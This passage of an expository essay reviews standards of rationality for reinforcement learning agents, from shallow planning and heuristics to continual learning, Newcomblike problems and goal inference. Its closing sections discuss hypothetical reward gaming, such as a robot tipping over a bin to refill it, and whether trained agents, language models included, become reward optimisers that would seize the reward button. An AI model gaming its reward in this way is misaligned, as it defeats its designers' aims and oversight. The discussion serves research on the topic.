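where γ_eval is the evaluation factor, γ the planning factor, R_max the largest reward, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, |Π| the number of policies just described, and n the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead, and it disappears when the factors are equal. The second is the cost of trusting an uncertain model, and it grows with γ but shrinks with more data. The limit is too loose to predict how large the loss will be. With γ_eval at 0.99 and rewards up to 1, no policy can lose more than 100, and at γ = 0.5 the first term alone is 98.

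The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave agents between 5 and 50 records of experience, each 10 steps long. The evaluation factor was always 0.99. On average, the best planning factor was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. More data also favoured a higher factor in almost all the individual MDPs.

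A similar pattern appeared in RockSample, a simulated exploration task, where the agent had an accurate simulator but could only sample a limited number of possible futures. Agents that looked a moderate number of steps ahead collected the most reward, and the best number of steps rose as the number of samples increased from 5,000 to 100,000. Having too few samples can therefore favor shorter planning, just as having a poor model can.

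Random MDPs may make short planning horizons look better than they are, because a poor first move in them seldom does lasting harm. In a maze with one distant reward, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead has no basis for choosing a direction. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, addresses a question of ecological rationality, though not under that name. It identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much an agent with an accurate model loses by looking less far ahead.

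### Easy choices in Tetris

Tetris, the computer game in which a player fits falling shapes into rows, gives an example of dominance in a long sequence of decisions. A program usually scores each possible placement by a weighted sum of features, such as the pile's height and the number of covered holes. If one placement leaves a lower pile and fewer holes than another, and is no worse on the other features, it scores better under any sensible weights.

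*Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (2016), by Şimşek and colleagues, reports that most choices in the game are easy. Simple dominance, cumulative dominance and noncompensatory weights are so common that a player can usually choose well without a good scoring function. A learning algorithm can use these patterns to discard bad placements before it has learned any weights.

Tetris can be hard even when most choices are easy, because the few hard ones may determine how long a game lasts. Algorta and Şimşek (2019) wrote in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* that existing programs fell far short of what expert players could achieve without time pressure.

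### Simple weights and satisficing in learning agents

Lichtenberg's doctoral thesis, *Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (University of Bath, 2023), builds rules of this kind into learning agents. Half of the thesis aims to reduce the data an agent needs by estimating values in a simple way. In related work, Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) described a method that penalises differences between feature weights. With a very large penalty all the weights are equal, as in tallying, and with no penalty the method is ordinary regression. When the researchers knew whether each feature's effect was positive or negative, the method outperformed several standard linear methods, including in Tetris.

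The other half of the thesis uses satisficing to reduce the computation needed to choose an action. Suppose an agent has 20 actions, 4 of them acceptable, and evaluates them in random order. If it takes the first acceptable one, it evaluates 4.2 actions on average. To find the best one, it would have to evaluate all 20.

Satisficing can also reduce the experience an agent needs. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy studied this in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2022). Suppose an agent has an unlimited number of arms, and each arm pays a fixed amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A Thompson sampling agent tries a new arm on every pull, because the value it samples for some untried arm is always higher than the best payment so far. It earns 0.5 per pull on average, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its expected return is 50. An agent that keeps the first arm to pay at least 0.9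 needs about ten pulls on average to find one, and its expected return is about 91.

As with the used-car seller, maximising return determines the best threshold, which is about 0.91 in this example and 0.76 if the discount factor is 0.9.

### Heuristics from trained networks

Training can also produce heuristics that nobody designed. In *Heuristics from Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (2022), Marcel Binz, Samuel Gershman and colleagues trained neural networks to choose the better of two options across many small problems, and penalised complex networks. The resulting heuristic depended on the information available about the features. When the features always came in order of importance, the networks relied on a single feature, much as take-the-best does. When the networks were given only the direction of each feature (whether a higher value was better or worse), they gave all the features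 about equal weight. When they were given neither the order nor the direction, they learned to combine several features with different weights.

In three experiments, people's choices changed between these conditions as the networks predicted. The networks learned their heuristics by minimising error under a limit on complexity, so the results support both ecological rationality and optimisation. They suggest that a psychologist can explain the same rule both by its fit with the environment and as the solution to an optimisation problem.

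### Small and large worlds

Gigerenzer's main objection to optimisation uses Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, a decision maker can list everything that might happen and give each possibility a probability, as in a lottery. In a large world, some possibilities or probabilities are unknown. Savage meant his decision theory for small worlds and thought it ridiculous to apply it in full even to planning a picnic. Gigerenzer argues that most important decisions belong to large worlds, where a model's optimal solution may work poorly for the real problem.

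In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of optimising a portfolio with the simple rule of dividing money equally among all the assets. None of the methods consistently beat equal shares across seven data sets. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to do so. The standard method is optimal if the investor knows the averages and correlations of future returns, but she has to estimate them.

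An MDP is a small world by definition, since it specifies every state and probability. An agent that computes an optimal policy in a learned model solves that small world exactly, but it may lose performance in the larger world outside the model. The experiments with planning horizons measure this loss.

Gigerenzer objects to optimisation under constraints for a related reason. An agent that searches until the cost of further search exceeds its benefit must know both quantities, so it needs more knowledge than an agent that ignores the cost. In his view, this brings back the all-knowing economic man whom Simon wanted to replace. The objection is fair against a theory of what people calculate, but weaker against resource rationality, whose defenders say that evolution and learning supply the rules people follow.

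### Consistency and success

*Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) divides theories of rationality into those that emphasise consistency with principles, such as the axioms of expected utility, and those that emphasise how well an agent achieves its goals. Ecological rationality belongs to the second group. Gigerenzer and Goldstein want to judge a rule by its speed and accuracy in the real world, and give consistency much less weight.

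Their own example of inconsistency comes from an earlier and stricter version of take-the-best, in which a cue decides only if the person knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. Suppose she knows these facts about three cities:

| Cue | City X | City Y | City Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Second | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Unknown | Yes |

She judges X larger than Y, Y larger than Z, and Z larger than X. This inconsistency would disappear if she did not know the second cue for Z, because she would then have no basis for comparing Y and Z. It would also disappear if she learned the first cue for Z. Her judgements can therefore become inconsistent and then consistent again as she learns more.

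Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy when we can measure accuracy directly. If someone judges city A to be larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A, at least one judgement must be wrong, but at least one must also be right. Someone who ranked the cities in reverse order would be consistent and wrong every time. Minimalist can produce circular judgements, yet its average accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points below that of the best methods.

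There may be no outside fact to check preferences against, and in that case consistency matters more. The usual argument for consistency is the money pump, but Pothos and Pleskac note that there is little evidence that people lose much through the inconsistencies they actually show. This is a reason to doubt that money pumps are common, but it doesn't show that an agent would be safe if it met one.

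The standard version of take-the-best is consistent, but it violates the continuity axiom because no amount of evidence from later cues can outweigh the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a rule still has a numerical representation, in a number system where one quantity can be infinitely larger than another.

Reinforcement learning mostly fits the theories that judge rationality by success. The return measures how well an agent does in its environment, and algorithms earn no reward for being consistent. Gigerenzer's complaint about consistency is therefore a weak objection to using the optimal policy as a standard, though a reward can represent the designer's preferences only if they are consistent.

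### Which rule to use

Defenders of optimisation reply that a collection of simple rules explains little until someone says which rule to use where. An accident in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's study shows how hard this can be. One of their rules, take-the-last, starts with whichever cue decided the previous question. In an early round, they presented the pairs in order, comparing the largest city with all the others, then the second largest, and so on. Take-the-last won by about 10 percentage points, which surprised the researchers even though they had created the order themselves. A cue that had just favoured the larger city was likely to do so again. When they shuffled the pairs, the rule's average accuracy was 64.5 per cent, below even Minimalist's.

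An agent can often learn which rule to use. Jiang and colleagues chose the planning factor by cross-validation, computing a policy from part of the data and testing it on the rest. At every sample size, the result was close to that of the best fixed factor, although they warn that the test can be misleading when data are scarce. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) chooses a separate horizon for each state, according to how much the model's errors build up around it. Its method learned more efficiently than those it was compared with.

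People seem to do something similar. In experiments by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in 2006, participants who received feedback moved towards take-the-best where they could safely decide on one cue, and towards weighing all the cues where they could not. Rieskamp and Otto explained this change as reinforcement learning over whole strategies, in which people learn from reward which rule to use and don't have to compute the best one in advance.

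### What optimisation can add

The café owner could do better than either of her two methods by starting from the common average and moving a third of the way towards each day's own average. After four weeks, this gives an error of about 67, compared with 100 for the separate averages and 75 for the common average. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love likewise concluded that giving some information less weight is better than ignoring it. They proved that the heuristics take-the-best and tallying are extreme cases of Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors, and in their simulations a prior of intermediate strength always did better.

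This is a good argument against the claim that ignoring information is valuable in itself. But the owner can calculate the fraction of a third only if she knows roughly how much the two days differ. If she expected them to differ by 40 customers when they really differ by 10, she would move eight ninths of the way and have an error of about 90. The crude common average would then be better than her calculation, which is optimal only if the difference she expected is right.

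Gigerenzer's approach has the same problem. Someone in a large world cannot check in advance that a simple rule suits it, just as she cannot check a Bayesian's prior. To prove that take-the-best loses no accuracy, one has to know that the cue weights are noncompensatory, and the researchers who compared it with regression knew the size of every city.

The two sides therefore agree more than their language suggests about what counts as success, but they disagree about whether the best possible policy is a useful standard when nobody can say what the possibilities are. If a designer has a good simulator or plenty of data, the case for optimisation is stronger, and simple rules mainly save computation. If data are scarce and the model is doubtful, an agent may earn more reward, and so come closer to optimal in the true environment, by following a simple rule than by maximising expected reward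 in its own model.

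## When no fixed optimal policy serves as the standard

Measuring an agent against the best policy for the true environment assumes that the agent could settle on such a policy and stop learning, and that the environment works the same way whichever policy the agent has. The first assumption can fail if the agent is too small to store any policy that stays good for long. The second can fail if people or programs that can predict the agent treat it differently because of what they expect it to do.

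### Learning without an end

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for treating learning as finding a solution. For example, once a program has played enough games of Go to play well, its designers can switch the learning off. The MDP encourages this view because every standard MDP has an optimal policy that never needs to change. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would rather treat learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving indefinitely. They leave open how to evaluate an agent that has no solution to reach.

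Learning might never finish if the world is far more complex than anything an agent inside it can represent. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward this idea, the big world hypothesis, in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that faster computers may not change this, because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail. An agent that cannot store everything it learns has to keep deciding what to remember and forget.

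Researchers often model an agent's limits by capping its memory or computation. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such caps can be arbitrary. They argue that an agent of any size is limited simply because it is part of the environment it is learning about.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis, that different models come to represent reality in the same way as they improve. If they are right, an agent trained in a good enough simulator might act well in the real world without further learning. Nobody has established either hypothesis, and which one holds may depend on the task. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) accept that checkers needs no further learning, because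 a program solved the game in 2007.

### Tracking in a world that never changes

Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver pointed out in 2007 that a limited agent can gain from constant adjustment even if its world stays the same. Behdin and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an agent whose observations leave out part of the state can do better by tracking, which means continually adjusting to recent experience, than by converging on a fixed answer.

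Suppose a robot mower repeatedly mows a garden of 200 rows in the same order. The first 100 rows always need a low blade and the other 100 always need a high one. The mower earns 1 for each row it cuts at the right height, but it cannot sense which row it is on and can store only one blade setting. With a fixed setting, it cuts half the rows correctly. If it changes the setting after every row that earns nothing, it makes a mistake only at the start of each stretch and cuts 99 per cent of the rows correctly.

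Tracking works here because neighbouring rows need the same setting. If low and high rows alternated, the tracking mower would get every row wrong after the first mistake, and a fixed setting would be better. A mower that could count rows would not need to track, since it could get every row right by following one unchanging rule.

### A definition of continual learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abel, Precup and colleagues call a reinforcement learning problem continual if none of the optimal agents ever stops learning. They define stopping relative to a set of behaviours called a basis, such as all the policies that a neural network of a certain size can represent. A learning rule selects a member of the basis after each new experience. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it acts exactly as one member of the basis would.

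They illustrate the definition with an environment that contains ten MDPs, each with its own rewards and transitions. At every step the active MDP has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing, and the agent cannot see which one is active. One Q-learner always moved its value estimates a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Another shrank its adjustments to zero over time, as the convergence proof for Q-learning requires. Over 250 runs the first learner collected more reward on average, which the researchers call unsurprising.

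The definition depends on the basis. If the basis contains only "always low" and "always high", the tracking mower switches between them forever and counts as a continual learner. If the basis also contains the rule "change the setting after a bad row", the same mower follows that rule forever and counts as never learning. Abel, Precup and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They defend this dependence by arguing that any definition of learning needs a point of reference, and that in practice a designer's hardware and choice of network determine the basis.

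This is a reasonable defence, but it means that continual learning still relies on optimality. The definition still picks out the agents that perform best, although it compares whole learning agents instead of fixed policies, as the older approach does. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality similarly picks out the best programs, and the best program for a small machine in a big world may well be one that keeps revising its own policy.

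### Hindsight rationality

Researchers normally estimate a policy's expected return by restarting the environment many times and averaging the results. But nobody can restart the real world, and an agent in it may never return to a situation it has left. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) therefore propose a different standard, which judges an agent by how well it acts in the situations it actually meets.

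They consider a systematic change to the agent's policies, which they call a deviation. For example, a deviation might replace whatever policy the agent selects with one fixed policy. The calculation has three steps:

1. At each moment in the agent's history, work out the expected discounted reward over a set number of future steps if the agent applied the deviation from then on.
2. Subtract the expected discounted reward over the same steps if the agent carried on as it was.
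3. Average these differences over all the moments so far.

The result is the deviation regret. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each of them approaches zero over time in any environment. Negative regret means that the deviation would have made things worse, so the agent fails only if some regret stays positive.

Suppose the garden has 150 low rows and 50 high ones, and the calculation looks one row ahead. A mower that always uses the high setting earns 0.25 per row. It would have earned 0.75 with the low setting, so its regret is 0.5. In the garden with 100 rows of each kind, its regret is zero, even though a tracking mower earns almost twice as much. Comparing an agent only with fixed policies is therefore a weak test in any one environment, but the agent must learn if its regret is to vanish in every environment.

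Bowling and Elelimy answer three objections, one of which is that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. They reply that an agent can estimate this if it acts randomly enough. If the agent takes an action 10 per cent of the time, it can count each resulting reward ten times to estimate the effect of always taking that action. The method is sound, but these weights multiply over a sequence of actions. After five such actions in a row, a single result would count 100,000 times, so the estimate could be very unreliable without a huge amount of experience.

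Another objection is that a deviation would have led the agent into different situations from those in its record. Bowling and Elelimy accept this. Their measure still starts from situations the agent reached, and it includes the consequences of a deviation for a limited number of steps. They interpret the regret as how much the agent would prefer to have applied the deviation in those situations.

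The last objection, which Bowling and Elelimy accept as fair, is that hindsight rationality cannot rank agents. Suppose one agent earns 1 at every step, while another starts by entering a room it can never leave, where every action earns 0. Once it is inside, no deviation would help. Its one mistake counts for less and less in the average, so its regret approaches zero, just like that of the successful agent. Hindsight rationality is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent has done overall. It is still useful for judging whether an agent adapts effectively, as Bowling and Elelimy suggest, but they concede that leaderboards may still need expected return.

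### Systems that learn after release

Behdin and colleagues apply the case for continual learning to products already in use. Most reinforcement learning systems learn before release and then follow a fixed policy until performance falls and engineers retrain them. Behdin and colleagues argue that this wastes information whenever the agent cannot reach an optimal policy but still receives a reliable reward signal. They give four reasons a fixed policy gets worse: the agent's own actions change its surroundings, outside conditions change, the designers' goals change, and the agent encounters situations its training never covered.

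Their examples include Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a model, collect users' reactions and begin the next update within about two hours. With this method, the tool showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced an algorithm that learns online how to match drivers with passengers, and gained more than $30 million a year in revenue.

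These cases show that frequent learning can help, but none of them compares a system that never stops learning with the same system retrained frequently. Cursor's method could be described as very frequent retraining. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining is a way of learning, and object mainly that engineers, not the agent, decide when it happens.

A fixed policy may be an advantage where safety matters, because engineers can test it before they release it. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies either deteriorate or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. However, human intervention also gives people a chance to test each new version. The researchers recognise that continual learning needs safeguards too, and recommend monitoring a learning system constantly and keeping a fallback policy ready.

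### When the environment responds to a policy

A driverless car may face an environment that depends on its policy as well as its actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, imagine a car that randomly chooses careful or aggressive driving each day, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving would probably do better. But if a company releases many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of these cars, which will lengthen their journeys and remove some of the safety benefit. The random trial measures the value of driving carefully on a given day, which may differ greatly from the value of a policy of always driving carefully.

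Bell and colleagues study environments in which rewards and transitions can depend on the agent's probability of choosing each action. They name these environments after Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In it, a person is shown a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that one, or left it empty if it expected her to take both.

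To turn this into a learning task, let p be the probability that the agent's policy takes one box. The predictor knows p and fills the closed box with a reward of M with probability p. The transparent box always contains k. The expected rewards are then

one box: pM

both boxes: pM + k

whole policy: pM + (1 − p)k

With Bell and colleagues' numbers, M = 10 and k = 5, this gives:

| Probability of taking one box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Expected reward of the policy |
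|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more in every row, so an agent that learns these values will take both more often. As it does, p falls and the predictor fills the closed box less often. Both values fall, but the gap stays at 5, so the agent takes both boxes more and more often until it earns 5 each time. An agent that always took one box would earn 10. This policy is optimal, but it violates the Bellman equation because it never takes the action with the highest value.

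### What value learners can converge to

Bell and colleagues explain the drift with the idea of a ratifiable policy, which selects only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. They prove that an agent's policy can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its learned values become accurate and it comes to choose the actions with the highest values. In the learning version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time.

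The result depends on exploration. An agent that starts by taking one box and never tries taking both has no reason to change, so it can keep earning 10 forever. Failing to explore led the Q-learner in the earlier two-action example to miss the better policy, but it helps this agent earn more.

If the predictor instead forecasts the agent's actual choice with 90 per cent accuracy, acting randomly does not make the agent harder to predict. Taking one box is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and taking both is worth 0.1 × 10 + 5 = 6. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary MDP, so a standard Q-learner will learn to take one box. They consider the version with p more realistic for AI systems, which can act randomly while their source code reveals the probabilities.

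A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, but learners may not reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death is waiting in the one he picks. Death predicts the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flip a fair coin. An ε-greedy learner always favours one city, so it cannot converge if it keeps exploring. In simulations of a variant where the best policy picks one city two thirds of the time, however, softmax learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

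Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which even softmax learners almost surely never converge. Learners also appear not to converge in their simulations of rock-paper-scissors, with a loss ten times as bad as a win is good, but they have no proof for that game. The optimal policy still exists in all these problems, but, contrary to the usual assumption, an agent cannot be relied on to find it by learning the value of each action. Bell and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead learn the value of whole policies.

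### The case for taking both boxes

Many philosophers think that taking both boxes is rational in the original problem. According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action by what it causes. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and nothing the person does now can change that. Taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1 million if the closed box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. A friend who could see inside the closed box would advise her to take both either way.

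*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the problem as a conflict between this dominance argument and maximising expected utility. The two conflict if the person treats her own choice as evidence of what the predictor did, as evidential decision theory recommends. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking one box is then worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. A causal decision theorist also maximises expected utility, but she uses the same probability that the box is full for both actions, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

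The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists such as Allan Gibbard and William Harper answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Someone who takes both boxes and finds $1,000 could never have won a million dollars, so her smaller winnings are no evidence that she chose badly from the options she had.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) holds that formalising the problem makes it clear that the optimal strategy is to take one box. That is the best policy in the formal version. But a causal decision theorist can agree that before the prediction it would be best to become someone who takes one box, and still hold that once the box is closed, the best action is to take both. The formal definition therefore settles the dispute only for someone who already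 judges rationality by policies rather than single actions.

The causal argument is weaker for an agent that plays repeatedly. If its policy today affects how the predictor fills the box tomorrow, taking one box has a causal benefit, like keeping a good reputation, and a far-sighted causal decision theorist would have reason to do it. The value learner ends up with 5 because each value it learns covers only one round and ignores how changing its policy affects later predictions.

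### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard that doesn't depend on what reward an untaken action would have brought. In one problem that motivates them, an agent has two options. The first gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would know which option it was going to choose, and so would know that the other gave a higher reward. Such an agent can't choose the option it believes is best, and this contradiction arises from assuming logical omniscience.

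Their agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a certain reward. The agent also estimates its own reward in each round. It is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions in the long run:

- Its estimates are not higher, on average, than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by an ever larger total.

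An algorithm can provably meet these conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose wealth and influence, while small regular payments to every hypothesis ensure that the agent never rules one out for good. The algorithm needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

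In the problem with two options, a hypothesis that recommends the first and promises 0.5 always yields the promised reward, so the agent learns to take the first option almost every time. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such an agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. With the rewards used above, "take one box and get 10" yields the promised reward whenever the agent tests it. "Take both and get 15" fails because the predictor foresees the choice and leaves the closed box empty. This does not directly contradict Bell and colleagues' result, because their predictor responds to the agent's probabilities, so an agent that usually takes one box will mostly find the closed box full when it occasionally tries both.

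Oesterheld and colleagues also criticise regret as a standard, using a variant of Newcomb's problem in which minimising regret leads to the lowest possible reward. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, that action pays ¼ + p/2 and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first action earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second action has no regret but earns only 0.25.

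Hindsight rationality can fail in the same way. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of the last 100 rounds in which the agent took one box, and regret is calculated over the next ten rounds without discounting. An agent that has always taken one box expects to earn 100 in those ten rounds. It would earn 145.5 by taking both, because the probability of a full box would fall slowly. Its regret for not taking both therefore stays high, although no policy earns more in the long run. An agent that always takes both has no positive regret for not switching to one box, but earns half as much. Calculating regret over enough rounds would correct this, provided the designer knew how many past rounds the predictor used.

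Bounded inductive rationality has weaknesses. It guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, and its agents consider only the reward in the current round. It also doesn't settle how two such agents will behave when they play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time, but the same theorem also allows them to defect almost all the time. In the proof, each agent tests defection only in rounds when the other defects too, so defection never looks profitable. The theorem gives no reason to expect that two agents trained separately would coordinate their tests in this way.

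## Whether trained agents pursue their reward

Every standard so far, from the optimal policy to bounded inductive rationality, measures an agent by the reward it gets. None of them requires the agent to pursue that reward or anything else.

Suppose a company wants a tidy office and trains a robot by giving it a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin. The designer's aim is a tidy office, and the reward signal is the points. If the robot learns to tip the bin over and refill it, an observer might say its goal is to put things in the bin. The robot may pursue even that goal badly, since it may drop half of what it picks up. Whether it acts rationally depends on whether we judge it by the office, the points or its apparent goal.

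### A reward for every policy

Any policy is optimal under a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. For example, a robot that drives in circles all day maximises a reward for driving in circles. If the reward is always 0, every policy is optimal. The claim that an agent maximises its reward is therefore informative only if the reward comes from somewhere other than the agent's behaviour. Qian and colleagues' measurements meet this condition because the rewards in Taxi and Cliff Walking existed before anyone trained the agents.

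An observer who doesn't know an agent's reward has to infer its goal from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine the goal. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's good sense and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

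Take a driver who goes home by the coast road every evening, although the motorway is ten minutes faster. She may want to get home quickly and be wrong about the traffic, or she may like the sea. The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. But these three explanations are among the simplest:

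| Reward function | Planner | Implied verdict on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Perfectly rational |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Always chooses the worst action |
| 0 for everything | Follows her policy whatever the reward | Could not have done better or worse |

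Any explanation that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to generate her policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy. Each explanation in the table needs only the policy and a few more lines of code. A sensible explanation also has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

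Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a driver's behavior fits the description that she wants to get home quickly and plans well, it also fits the description that she wants to get home late and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. The second description is hardly longer than the first. Watching her for longer would not help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

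The part of the argument about opposite goals holds for any ordinary programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the ones in the table. Their evidence is that people disagree with one another, and with their own earlier judgements, about what is rational.

### Assumptions and evidence from inside

Most methods for inferring goals get round the problem with an assumption, commonly that people choose well apart from random errors, as in the softmax rule. This assumption fails when errors are systematic, because a mistake someone makes every day looks like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues instead allow for particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, and infer them together with the person's preferences. Resource rationality might supply the assumptions by explaining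 biases as a good use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

Another approach is to change what the driver believes. If she hears that the motorway is faster and switches to it, she probably wanted to get home quickly. Strictly speaking, her response is part of her policy, so the theorem covers it too. The inference relies on people using new information to get what they want, an assumption few observers would reject.

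The theorem concerns only behaviour, so evidence from inside a system can add to it. If a program contains a list of rewards and a procedure that searches for the actions with the highest total, an engineer can read the goal from the code. Neural networks seldom have such clearly labelled parts, so researchers have to find internal activity that seems to represent reward, then test whether changing it changes what the network does.

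### When a different reward serves the designer better

A designer who knows exactly what she wants may still do better to reward something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) developed this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis applied it to limited agents in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. The optimal reward problem is to find

r⋆ = argmax over r of E[U(h_r)]

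where h_r is the history that results when reward r guides the agent, and U is the designer's own measure of success.

In the earlier two-action example, an agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.4 always chooses A, although B is better for a designer who evaluates the result with a factor of 0.9. If the designer adds an internal reward of 0.5 for choosing B, the agent values B at 1.83 and always choosing A at 1.67, so it chooses B immediately. The return by the designer's measure, which excludes the bonus, rises from 10 to 18.

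An agent that could plan with a factor of 0.9 would choose B without the bonus. If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the best internal reward never does worse than it, and helps only if the agent has some limit to overcome. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg and colleagues propose improving the internal reward while the agent is acting, so the designer doesn't have to get it right in advance.

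The same reasoning may explain why animals enjoy things that do not directly help them survive or breed. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated creatures whose evolutionary success depended only on eating. The best internal reward function also rewarded opening boxes, and creatures with it learned to open boxes before the boxes held any food.

The optimal reward problem is a case of Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality in which the designer can change only the reward. An agent's departures from the designer's reward are therefore not, on their own, a sign of bad design. The agent with the bonus, for example, benefits the designer by pursuing something she doesn't value.

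### Reward as a training signal

In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two requirements for whatever serves as reward in people. It should provide simple signals that update behaviour, and it should be something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. The bonus for choosing B meets the first requirement, but it has no value to the designer.

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes AI systems' behaviour but does not generally become their goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which concern rubbish and bins because the robot has never interacted with the button.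 If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no motive to press it, and may even have a motive not to, because pressing it could train the robot to stop clearing rubbish.

Turner argues that selection for high reward doesn't show that trained agents pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with it. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people care more about food and friends than about how many descendants they have.

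Another objection is that some algorithms provably reach an optimal policy, even if that policy involves seizing the button. But for an agent that learns by trial and error, the proofs hold only if it keeps trying every action, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner adds that people avoid becoming drug addicts partly by never trying the drugs.

Critics reply that the argument covers too few systems. Turner limits it to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, and he accepts that AIXI would maximise its reward signal. A model-based program can search explicitly for actions with high predicted reward. Model-free training can also produce a network that learns and plans within a task, possibly with reward as its goal. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can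 strengthen their reasoning about both from the start. Turner has since accepted the point about language models and thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doubts that ordinary training will produce them.

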